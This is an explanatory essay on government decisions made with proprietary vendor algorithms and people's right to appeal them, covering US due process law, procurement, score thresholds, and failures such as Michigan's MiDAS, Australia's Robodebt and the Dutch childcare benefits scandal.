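# Government decisions made by privately owned algorithms, and the right to appeal them

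## What is an automated government decision, and what does a right to appeal consist of?

An automated government decision is a decision about a person or a firm that software makes alone, or that an official makes by adopting the software's output. Governments use such software to pay and stop benefits, choose tax returns for audit, screen travelers and look for fraud. Much of it is proprietary, meaning that a company owns the code, the data or the model and may keep them secret from the public and from the agency that relies on them. A vendor is a company that builds, supplies or runs a system for a public body. An appeal is a request that someone with the power to change a decision reconsider it on its merits. It is hard to reconsider a decision well when neither the person appealing nor the official they deal with can see how the software reached its result.

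Automated government decisions predate the current generation of AI by decades. According to Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), the starting point for the legal debate, US agencies began using computers to assist with case decisions in the 1970s, and by 2008 every state had automated a significant part of its benefits administration. Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued that computers had gone from helping officials apply rules to making the decisions themselves, but lawyers had designed the procedures that protect people with human decision-makers in mind.

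### From statute to fine: an invented case

Suppose a shop with six employees, Harbor Remittance, sends money abroad for migrant workers. A legislature passes a statute that requires such firms to report suspicious transfers and lets a financial regulator fine those that don't. The regulator issues a rule that defines "suspicious" and sets the fine at $2,000 for each missing report. It licenses 9,000 firms and cannot inspect them all, so it buys software that gives each one a risk score, a number that ranks people, firms or places by the predicted chance of some outcome. Harbor scores 91 out of 100, largely because its customers pay in cash and send money to the same two countries. The regulator inspects the 180 firms with scores in the top 2 percent, including Harbor. An investigator spends three weeks examining Harbor's books, and a second program compares the firm's transfers with its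 reports and lists 31 transfers that it should have reported. An official signs a fine of $62,000. Harbor asks the regulator's appeals office to reconsider, loses, and goes to court.

A vendor can be involved in almost every step after the statute is written. Its programmers may turn the rule into code, choose the data behind the score, run the scoring on the vendor's servers, and write the program that lists the 31 transfers, calculates the fine and prints the letter. A fault in the scoring sends an investigator to the wrong place, and a fault in the matching program produces a fine for reports that Harbor never owed.

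Governments and companies often split the work. Citron found that in Colorado's benefits system, state programmers wrote the policy into tables. A company called EDS built the engine that applied those tables, and then ran the system. Thirty-eight states had hired contractors to build and oversee the computers behind Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and twenty of them had hired EDS.

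### Software that informs, recommends or decides

Software informs when it gives an official a fact or a number to use in forming a view, as when an inspector reads Harbor's score alongside the rest of its file. It recommends when it proposes an outcome, such as 31 breaches and a fine of $62,000. It decides when the outcome takes effect without anyone's approval. Citron gives examples from practice. One program decided when it enrolled children in free school lunches by matching their names against benefit rolls. Benefits systems in Colorado, Texas, California and Florida recommended outcomes, and caseworkers issued the final decisions. Some Medicaid systems decided first and left human review for later. If a doctor billed for twelve services and the policy normally covered ten, the computer paid for ten without checking for exceptional circumstances, and the doctor could then ask an official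 to look again.

These labels describe how an agency has set up a system, which may differ from how its staff use it. If an official signs every recommendation the software makes, the decisions are automated, even if the agency formally assigns them to a person. Meaningful human involvement means review by someone with the information, time and authority to depart from the software's output. Citron doubted that most reviewers came close to this standard, because people tend to presume that a computer is right.

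Software can also make decisions when nobody thinks of it as doing so. In 2005 Florida took benefit applications only through an online form, and the form's menu had no option for relatives applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled them to apply. Caseworkers could not override the menu, so these relatives could not apply until the state settled a lawsuit and agreed to change the form.

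### Selection decisions and determinations

Harbor's story involves two legally different decisions. The choice to inspect the firm is a selection decision, meaning a choice of whom to audit, inspect, stop or investigate, made before any formal finding. The fine is a determination, meaning a formal decision that changes someone's rights or duties. Most rights to appeal apply only to determinations.

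In the United States the reason is due process, which the Supreme Court described in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) as a constraint on government decisions that deprive people of liberty or property. Before making such a decision, the state must give notice, reasons and a fair hearing. In March 1972 a state agency sent George Eldridge, who received disability benefits, a questionnaire about his health. The questionnaire began a check but took nothing from him, and his lawsuit concerned the later decision to stop his payments. The case was not about selection by software, but the same reasoning suggests that Harbor has nothing to appeal on the day the inspector arrives. An appeal against the fine would depend on whether Harbor failed to report the 31 transfers. If it did, showing that its score should have been 40 would help it little.

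Selection still harms Harbor, which loses three weeks of its owner's time and perhaps its bank's confidence. Citron describes a US border program that gave international travelers a terrorism risk score, which the government planned to keep for fifteen years and which travelers could not see. Another program compared passengers with the "No Fly" list and reportedly mislabeled about 1,500 people a week as terrorists. She treated the resulting delays and refusals as losses of liberty, which would mean that due process applies before the formal finding. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) went further, calling for a meaningful chance to challenge adverse decisions based on scores and for regulators to be able to test the scoring systems. In Harbor's case the regulator is the vendor's customer, so its test would not be independent.

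### What a right to appeal contains

The standard American account for determinations comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without a hearing. After they sued, the city began to give seven days' notice with reasons and let recipients send a written statement to a more senior official. But recipients could appear in person before a hearing officer only after their payments stopped. The Court held that the city had to hold the hearing before stopping payments.

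The Court first required "timely and adequate" notice that gave the reasons for the proposed cut. For Harbor, this means a letter that names the 31 transfers and the part of the rule each one broke. A letter stating only that the firm is "high risk" would not be enough. Agencies have made such notice standard procedure. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Legal Aspects Manual*, for instance, tells staff to mail written notice at least ten days before they act. Whoever decides the case must give reasons again at the end, explaining the result and citing the evidence for it.

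Software causes the most trouble with access to the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on an older principle that the government must disclose the evidence behind its case so that the person can show it to be untrue, and it added a right to cross-examine witnesses. The Court had in mind witnesses with poor memories or a grudge. Nobody can cross-examine a matching program, so the nearest equivalent is to inspect the code and data or to question someone who understands them. With a proprietary system, that person may work for the vendor.

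The decider must also be impartial and must not have taken part in the decision under review. An appeals officer at Harbor's regulator who never met the investigator satisfies both requirements. But her decision still depends on the software if she checks the fine by running the same program again.

The last part is a remedy. Under New York's rules, a recipient who won the later hearing received all the money the city had wrongly withheld. An appeals office that could only apologize to Harbor would not offer an appeal in this sense.

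Harbor should not expect the full *Goldberg* hearing before it pays. The Court required a prior hearing because a welfare recipient may have nothing to live on while she waits, and it contrasted her with a blacklisted government contractor and a taxpayer who has lost an exemption. It also accepted that officials may sometimes act first and hold the hearing later when the public is at risk, citing the seizure of spoiled food and the suspension of an exemption from stock registration rules. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed had no right to the money. He also complained that the majority was weighing interests by its own sense of fairness, which gave no way to predict the next decision.

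### How much process is due

Six years later, in Eldridge's case, the Court turned the weighing into a test. Powell listed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. The Court ruled against Eldridge. Powell reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, and that the decision to stop them is usually based on medical reports, which a person can answer well enough in writing. He reached this result even though people whose payments had stopped waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing.

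The second factor matters most for software. To get access to the matching program, Harbor would have to show that access is likely to prevent mistakes, which it can hardly do without first seeing the program. Powell also wrote that the rules of due process depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." A program with a low average error rate fares well under that standard even if its errors fall mostly on small shops that deal in cash.

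Citron objected to the way the test counts costs and concluded that courts should weigh the expense of a safeguard against all the cases the program will decide. An agency pays for an oral hearing every time it holds one, but a software correction carries over to later cases almost free of charge. Suppose the matching program mistakes refunds for new transfers, which adds $10,000 to Harbor's fine, and an expert would charge $60,000 to find the fault. In Harbor's case alone, the expert's fee is six times what the safeguard could save, and a court would probably refuse it. If the same fault adds $10,000 to each of 150 firms' fines, however, $1.5 million is at stake and the fee is 4 percent of that.

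The arithmetic holds only if somebody makes the correction. Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer based on income limits that no law authorized, and officials corrected it almost two years after a Denver newspaper reported the problem. The argument also fits best where programmers have written rules line by line. A statistical model that ranks firms by patterns in past data may have no single faulty line for an expert to find.

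### Appeal and judicial review

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was the best decision. It normally comes last. Eldridge could have asked the state agency to reconsider his case, then had a hearing before an administrative law judge (an official who hears cases inside the agency), then asked the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council to review the case, all before going to court. Instead, he went straight to court. In their opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the justices allowed this because he was challenging the procedure itself, which was a separate question from whether he was still disabled.

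An appeals officer may think Harbor's $62,000 fine too harsh for a first offense and halve it. A judge will ordinarily ask whether the regulator had the power to impose the fine, followed its own procedures and had evidence for its findings. If so, the judge may leave the fine alone even if it is severe. Judges also need a record of how the decision was made. Citron found that the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas did not record the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, which left a court little to examine.

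### Correcting one decision or changing the rule

If Harbor wins its appeal, its fine shrinks, but the program goes on misreading refunds at the other 149 firms until someone changes it. Appeals correct decisions one at a time. Changing the rule behind all of them is a political process, in which voters elect legislators, who amend statutes, and agencies usually have to invite public comment before they adopt new rules.

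American law has distinguished decisions about individuals from general rules for more than a century, as Citron shows with two Supreme Court cases. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Court required a hearing for people who owed a special tax because the city had based the tax on facts particular to each of them. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), it refused a hearing over an across-the-board tax, reasoning that not everyone can have a direct voice in a rule that covers more than a few people, so those who dislike the rule must persuade their representatives.

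An appeal can succeed without public support, so even an unpopular money-transfer shop can win one, but winning leaves the rule in place. A vote can change the rule for everybody, but slowly, and only if enough people know the rule exists and care about it.

Citron's central argument is that software blurs this line. She imagines a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, spends two weeks with her sister and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can raise her food stamps, but the computer system does not classify her that way. If a caseworker entered her facts wrongly, she needs a hearing. If a programmer excluded anyone who stays with relatives, the state has in effect adopted a new rule without telling the public, and the proper remedy is political. The woman cannot tell which happened, so she does not know whether to appeal or to campaign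 for a change in the rule.

### Terms of service

The regulator also has a contract with its vendor. Terms of service are the contract under which a company offers its product, and the company can usually write and change them itself. An AI company's terms include a usage policy, which lists prohibited uses of its models. Harbor's regulator would have accepted terms like these, or negotiated its own, before scoring any firms. Harbor was not a party to the contract, had no say in its wording and normally could not enforce it, yet a clause that keeps the model confidential may in practice determine whether Harbor ever sees the evidence against it. A person can also agree by contract to give up a hearing in exchange for a service. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes this "contractual creep" toward automated adjudication, on the ground that nobody should induce vulnerable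 people to sign away basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation suggests they would be better off.

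## How does policy pass from officials to a company's software?

Harbor's regulator bought software that gave high scores to shops dealing in cash, without ever deciding that such shops deserve more inspections. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argued in *Procurement as Policy* that such purchases often make policy without anyone treating them as policy. They were writing about machine learning, in which software learns patterns from past examples rather than following rules written by hand. People still have to decide what the software should predict, which examples it should learn from and which kind of mistake is worse. An agency that buys a finished product adopts the vendor's decisions, usually without public comment and often without knowing what they are.

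### Buying a finished product

In 2023 Senator Gary Peters told a hearing on AI and procurement that US federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), which quotes him, reports that experts put the share higher in state and local government, where agencies are less likely to have staff who can build AI.

American purchasing rules are meant to secure a good price, fair competition and low risk, and officials buy a scoring model much as they buy other goods. Mulligan and Bamberger note that usually only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase, so Harbor could not challenge this one. Agencies must normally invite public comment on new rules, but federal law exempts contracts from this requirement.

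Agencies sometimes buy software without holding a competition. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), a report for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, described two ways this happens. Emergency exemptions let an agency choose a vendor directly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the consulting firm Deloitte earned more than $410 million this way from at least eight states that needed software for unemployment claims. Under cooperative purchasing, one state negotiates a master agreement and agencies in other states buy from it without negotiating their own terms. *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, written by researchers in Tech Policy Press, raised a similar problem for local governments, which need some way to review AI proposals that bypass the usual call for bids.

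### What the vendor has already chosen

A vendor has to decide what its score predicts, which engineers call the target variable. Harbor's regulator wants to find firms that fail to report suspicious transfers, but nobody has a complete list of those firms. The vendor might use past fines instead, so the score would predict which firms get fined. If inspectors used to concentrate on small shops, small shops would score high. Mulligan and Bamberger describe the same substitution in software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Designers cannot observe every crime, so they use re-arrest, which also depends on where the police patrol.

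The vendor also chooses the data and the kind of model, and either sets the weight of each factor or leaves that to the training process. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that the choice between one model for everyone and separate models for different groups is itself a policy decision. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores with mostly Muslim East African customers from accepting food stamps, after a system that searched payment records for fraud flagged them. The department cited large purchases minutes apart and totals in even dollar amounts. A Seattle reporter found that customers who lacked transportation shopped in groups and bought in bulk, sometimes a whole goat at a time, and that customers ordered meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. A model fitted to food stamp users as a whole could not identify these habits as normal.

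Other choices are default settings, which staff can change but may never look at. Amazon's face-matching product, Rekognition, came with a confidence threshold of 80 percent, although Amazon's guide recommended 99 percent for many police uses. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union used the default to compare members of Congress with a database of people police had arrested. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5 percent of Congress, and a disproportionate number of them were Black or Latino.

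### Choosing a threshold

One software setting can change which filings are investigated, as this invented example shows. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000,000 filings a year, of which 1 percent, or 10,000, are non-compliant. Its software scores every filing and sends those above a threshold to an investigator. With a low threshold, the software catches 80 percent of the non-compliant filings and wrongly flags 5 percent of the compliant ones. With a high threshold, it catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent.

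| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant filings caught | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Non-compliant filings missed | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Compliant filings flagged | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| Total flagged | 57,500 | 15,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 38% |

Most flags are wrong at either setting, because compliant filings outnumber non-compliant ones by 99 to 1. Lowering the threshold catches 2,000 more non-compliant filings and exposes 39,600 more compliant ones to investigation, or about 20 for each extra catch. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a missed filing harms the public and how much an investigation burdens an innocent firm. A regulator looking for terrorist financing might accept the trade, while one looking for late paperwork probably shouldn't. Officials could defend either choice in public, but no one has to defend it if the vendor sets the threshold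 and the agency doesn't change it.

The best threshold also depends on the size of the regulator's staff. If the regulator can check only 10,000 of the flagged filings and picks them at random, it will find about 1,400 non-compliant filings with the low threshold and about 3,800 with the high one. A vendor is unlikely to know how many investigators each customer has.

A vendor's test results can mislead a buyer too. Suppose the vendor tested the low threshold on a population in which 5 percent of filings were non-compliant. With the same detection rates, 46 percent of its flags would have been correct, compared with 14 percent for this regulator. An agency therefore needs to test a product on its own population. Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, before the state had tested it locally, even though a report to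 the state had stressed the need to do so.

### Working inside the software

Once the system is running, staff do their work on its screens, and the design of those screens can rule out reasoning that the law allows. This can happen even without a vendor. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) created its own Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, for the examiners who make the first decision on disability claims. According to *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the program documented an examiner's analysis and was meant to ensure that she considered every relevant policy. It then produced a written explanation for allowing or denying the claim. The office later reported that every site except the one in Texas had eCAT by May 2011.

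Examiners decide these claims in five steps. *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (Social Security Administration, 2024) explains that the agency published guidelines for the last step in 1979 to make decisions more consistent. They consist of three tables and one numbered rule, 204.00. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) reports that the agency did not amend the regulation but configured version 9.0 of the eCAT program so that examiners could not inadvertently use Rule 204.00 to settle a claim.

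Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, worries most about such cases reaching court. Judges read the explanation that the software helped to write. If the software's screens never offered the examiner a line of reasoning, the explanation won't include it, and a judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option. Another legal question is whether an agency must invite public comment before making such a change.

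The agency apparently wanted to prevent a mistake, and Talbert doesn't say how many claims came out differently because of the change. He also says examiners must use eCAT, although a Social Security Administration document gives separate instructions to staff who use another system, DCPS. Still, the episode shows that whoever controls the configuration can change how a regulation works in every case at once. A public agency controlled eCAT's configuration and could reverse the change itself, but with a proprietary system the vendor may have that control.

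### What an agency can find out

Agencies often know little about the systems they have bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests about six programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how developers had built it. In most of the other places, documents showed that the agency had no access to the algorithm. Most agencies had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve or how they would measure its success.

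A Wisconsin judge saw Eric Loomis's COMPAS score before sentencing him, and in 2017 Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, conceded that using gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question. But he advised the Court not to take the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender.

An agency can also ask the vendor about a product before buying it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has written a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 39 completed FactSheets and reported on interviews with 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 by how much they disclosed. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were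 for. On training data, 22 of the 39 received the lowest score, including one that mentioned only "tens of thousands of images." Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy.

The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of FactSheets. Vendors told the researchers that they saw it as a chance to attract customers, but also worried about competitors and legal exposure. Some buyers did not want the detail. One city official said they cared about how the product would solve the problem, not about the programming. A blank answer doesn't prove that a vendor never tested its product, and some officials used thin answers to start a longer conversation. The products also included chatbots and tools for reviewing permits, so the results may not carry over to fraud scores. But an official trying to choose a threshold needs error rates, and more than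 half of these vendors volunteered no performance figures.

### Dependence on one supplier

Fergusson's report for EPIC, published in September 2023, is the widest survey of such contracts. EPIC sent records requests to agencies in 27 states and the District of Columbia, searched contract databases in all 50 states, and found 621 contracts worth an estimated $720 million. Ten vendors accounted for more than $715 million of that.

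These totals should be read with some caution. Fergusson counted as AI any system that automates a process or that aids or replaces a human decision, including simple programs that apply fixed rules. Some multi-state agreements had no total price, so EPIC assumed that each participating state had bought everything on offer. The same chatbot service therefore appears at $2,372,080 for both Alabama and Alaska. Other contracts had no usable price, and 21 of the 47 agencies on EPIC's list of requests supplied no relevant documents. The survey is more useful as evidence of what the contracts contain than of how much states spend.

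Some of the contracts gave the vendor the exclusive right to operate and maintain the system. Others were for software as a service, in which the agency pays to use a program that the vendor controls. The housing authority in Washington, D.C., pays a company called RentGrow for each search on a prospective tenant and has no direct access to the process that produces the reports. Secrecy clauses and trade secret claims keep outsiders from checking the systems. When EPIC asked Illinois for documents about a system that looks for unemployment fraud, the state withheld several as "proprietary and confidential."

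An unhappy agency can change vendors, but it may have to pay for a whole new system. Michigan paid Fast Enterprises $47 million in 2013 to build and run its unemployment insurance system, and in 2022 agreed to pay Deloitte another $78 million to replace it. An agency that buys its scores also has less reason to employ people who could build or check a scoring model. Without them, it must rely on the vendor to explain a fault and set the price of fixing it. Fergusson describes a shortage of technical staff in government, as do Mulligan and Bamberger. It is reasonable to infer that buying software makes the shortage worse, though this is harder to demonstrate.

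A buyer that cannot change a model can still adjust its scores afterwards, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group of people. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six adjustments of this general kind on early warning systems, which colleges use to predict which students will drop out so that advisors can contact them. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and simulated a vendor's restrictions by working only with the model's scores and the college's own data, without inspecting or retraining the model.

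The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. For a college, an error means that no advisor calls a struggling student, or that a student who is coping well takes up a scarce appointment. Two of the adjustments favored groups that were already ahead, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to judge whether it was disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the measures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors students experience persist or get worse.

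The vendor's restrictions explain only part of this. When groups succeed at different rates, no method can satisfy all three of the common fairness measures the study discusses, whoever owns the model. A college with its own model could also make the mistake about group size, but it could change what the model predicts or the data it learns from, which a buyer under these restrictions could not. The study covers one college and simulated restrictions, and it presents the results as indicative.

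### Why agencies buy anyway

Agencies have good reasons to buy software rather than build it. A vendor can spread the cost of development over many customers, while an agency that builds its own system pays for all of it. Fergusson, a critic of the practice, reports that many state agencies were short of money and staff as demand for benefits grew, and that they struggle to recruit people who understand AI. Mulligan and Bamberger accept that agencies often buy off the shelf because they are realistic about what their staff can do. Buying can also be faster, which mattered to states facing a surge of unemployment claims in the pandemic.

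Another argument for such software is consistency, since two people with the same illness shouldn't get different answers because they had different examiners. Evidence from eCAT partly supports this. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found in 2011 that the tool led to better documented decisions. The blog post *eCAT Works?* (2011) reproduces a passage of the audit, which found that in a sample of 500 cases, examiners who could decide many claims without a doctor's approval allowed claims at a rate closer to the national average when they used eCAT. Examiners of this type had been allowing more claims than average, which suggests that those with eCAT allowed fewer. The passage doesn't show whether the extra refusals were correct. Consistency is a benefit of software in general, so an agency can also get it from a system of its own.

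Some agencies build their own software. Oregon has used its own digital systems to manage long-term care since 1995. Others have bought software on better terms. Arizona required the contractor for its benefits system to host it in the state's cloud environment and to support training for state officials. Michigan's contract with Deloitte requires the company to deposit its source code with an independent agent, who can check it against the running software whenever the state requests the check and pays for it, but Michigan would still need somebody who can read the code and judge whether it follows the law.

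## What happened when governments automated benefits and other individual decisions?

Michigan hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which Fast Enterprises had built for the state's unemployment agency. In October 2013, the agency began letting MiDAS decide whether people had committed fraud. MiDAS was proprietary, as was the software behind the teacher scores that Houston's school district bought. But some of the worst failures came from software that governments built or ran themselves, in Idaho, Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa.

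### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan employers report wages by the quarter, while the state pays unemployment benefits by the week. The state's MiDAS software could spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, so someone who earned everything in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have hidden wages in March. The software then sent the worker questions, often through an online account she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she did not answer within ten days, it could find her guilty of fraud without any official reviewing the case.

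*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* reports that the program charged more than 40,000 people and billed them about five times their original benefits. State law allowed the agency to reclaim the benefit and add a penalty of four times the amount. The paper also reports that 93 percent of the charges were wrong. That rate comes from the state's review of about 22,000 findings that the software made alone, so it may not hold for cases that staff also examined.

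Claimants had 30 days to appeal a fraud finding. Many first learned of the finding when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline had passed. After a group of workers and a union sued in federal court in 2015, the agency stopped letting the software make fraud findings alone.

Getting compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, also begun in 2015, Grant Bauserman sued on behalf of people whose money the state had seized. The state argued that he had sued too late, and then that nobody could claim damages from it for this kind of constitutional violation. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

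### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district paid SAS, a software company, to score its teachers. SAS's program, EVAAS, compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardized tests with that of students across Texas, and attributed the difference to the teacher. The district used low scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts.

Teachers saw their scores but could not check them. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, and the district did not have the code either. A teacher could ask for a hearing before losing her job, but she had no way to show that the program had miscalculated her score. Even an obvious mistake was hard to fix, because each score depended on the results of other teachers. Correcting one could change the rest, and the district did not want to pay to rerun the whole analysis.

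The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify scores that might lead to their dismissal. He rejected their separate claim that using the scores was irrational. He thought SAS could keep its methods secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The two sides settled before trial that October, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

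The ruling therefore never became a final judgment that secret scores are unlawful. The case is still one of the clearest examples of a vendor's secrecy preventing a meaningful appeal, because the official who heard the appeal knew no more about how the score was calculated than the teacher did.

### Idaho's disability budgets

A public agency can be just as secretive about its own software. Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care that lets about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. State employees built a spreadsheet formula that turned an assessment of each person's needs into an annual budget. In 2011 many people received letters giving them a much smaller budget, with no explanation.

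When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked for the formula, the state told them it was a trade secret, and they had to go to court to get it. Until then, a person who appealed could argue that she needed more care, but not that the state had calculated her budget wrongly. Many of the people affected also had disabilities that made it hard to appeal without help.

The lawyers brought *K.W. v. Armstrong* in 2012, and it became a class action, a lawsuit in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Once they had the formula, they could see that the state had thrown out much of its historical records because of errors and gaps, and had fitted the formula to the rest. In 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable that it violated due process. A 2017 settlement required Idaho to develop a new one.

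*Automated States* (2023) describes a similar plan for Australia's disability insurance scheme. Standard tests would have assigned each person one of 400 template budgets. Officials wanted to stop favoring applicants who could produce a good set of recent medical reports, which is a respectable reason to use a formula. Critics called the plan "robo-planning" and expected smaller, less suitable packages. The government shelved the plan in July 2021, before using it to set anyone's budget.

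### Australia's Robodebt

A simple formula went badly wrong in an Australian government program, popularly called Robodebt, that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services built and ran the program, and expanded it across the country in 2016. The software compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that people had declared to the welfare agency every two weeks. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each two-week period.

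The law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight. Suppose a café worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all. She is out of work for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reports no income, and receives A$550 each time. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. These rates are invented, but the method is the one Robodebt used.

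| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$425 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$550 | A$125 |
| Correct benefit over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,625 |
| Supposed debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

She owes nothing, but the software produces a debt equal to 77 percent of everything she received. Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it gives wrong results for casual and seasonal workers, who are also the people most likely to move on and off benefits.

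People usually learned of the problem from a letter asking them to explain the difference online. Some had moved and first heard about it from a debt collector. The café worker would have needed payslips that might be several years old to defend herself, because the department had stopped gathering this evidence from employers. Before Robodebt, staff had sometimes used averages too, but they usually made further inquiries first.

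In his 2021 decision approving a Robodebt settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis. It had collected about A$751 million of that. He called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" in the administration of social security.

Australia's appeals system failed even though it was well developed and included independent tribunals that could review the merits of a case. *Automated States* estimates that these tribunals corrected only about one in 2,000 Robodebt errors. The department's printouts were full of acronyms and hard for recipients to follow, and its internal reviewers tended to look for basic mistakes, such as wrong information about whether someone lived with a partner. In Sweden's student welfare program, by contrast, case officers explained income discrepancies and let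 people correct them immediately.

Some people persuaded a tribunal that averaging was unlawful. *Automated States* argues that the government "gamed" the process. When the government lost a case, it cancelled or recalculated the debt and did not appeal to the next level, where the tribunal published its decisions. Other recipients and their lawyers therefore could not easily learn of these rulings, and the department kept sending debt notices.

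Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court after the government took her tax refund. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated by averaging alone, and it stopped raising debts this way. A class action followed, and in 2021 the court approved A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that officials had been warned that the scheme might be unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay the victims another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

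*Automated States* does not blame automation as such. Earlier welfare software had helped Australian staff avoid serious errors while the agency was losing experienced people. Robodebt used a rule with no legal basis and removed most of the human work that might have exposed it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the courts approved the rule that did the most damage. The tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share, officials reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €500 of her own contribution might have to repay all of it.

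The administration also built software to choose whose claims to check. From 2013 a model gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications did not know why those applications had scored high. Parents could not appeal or even see the score, which was a selection decision. Officials made the determination that parents had to repay, under a harsh reading of the law. The software alone did not cause the scandal, and some of the worst cases came from investigations of entire childcare agencies.

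Tens of thousands of parents faced wrongful repayment demands, many for tens of thousands of euros. They learned of the accusation when the allowance stopped or the bill arrived. Officials often refused payment plans to parents they had labeled as acting with intent or gross negligence, and families lost savings, jobs and homes. Many parents appealed, but officials gave them incomplete or heavily blacked-out files. The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

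Lawyers, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and two persistent members of parliament exposed the practice. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, blamed ministers and officials, as well as the legislators who had passed such a strict law and the judges who had enforced it. The government resigned in January 2021. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, but sorting out individual claims has taken years.

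### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's case is still before the courts, and the government still defends the system. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) administers the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 as pandemic relief. It became the country's first large social grant to run entirely online, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains.

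New regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online, lowered the income limit from R595 a month to R350, and made a check of the applicant's bank account override other evidence. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, according to the High Court's judgment on the grant, *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital process. The lower income limit would have excluded many people even if clerks had processed the forms by hand, so it isn't possible to say how much of the fall the software caused. After another lawsuit, the government agreed to raise the limit to R624.

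SASSA compares applicants with tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population records, and asks banks how much money has reached their accounts. Suppose an unemployed woman's sister sends her R700 to buy school shoes for the sister's children. R700 is above the limit, and the software checks only the amount, so the woman loses that month's grant even though the money wasn't hers to live on. The official records can also be out of date, listing someone as employed long after she has lost her job.

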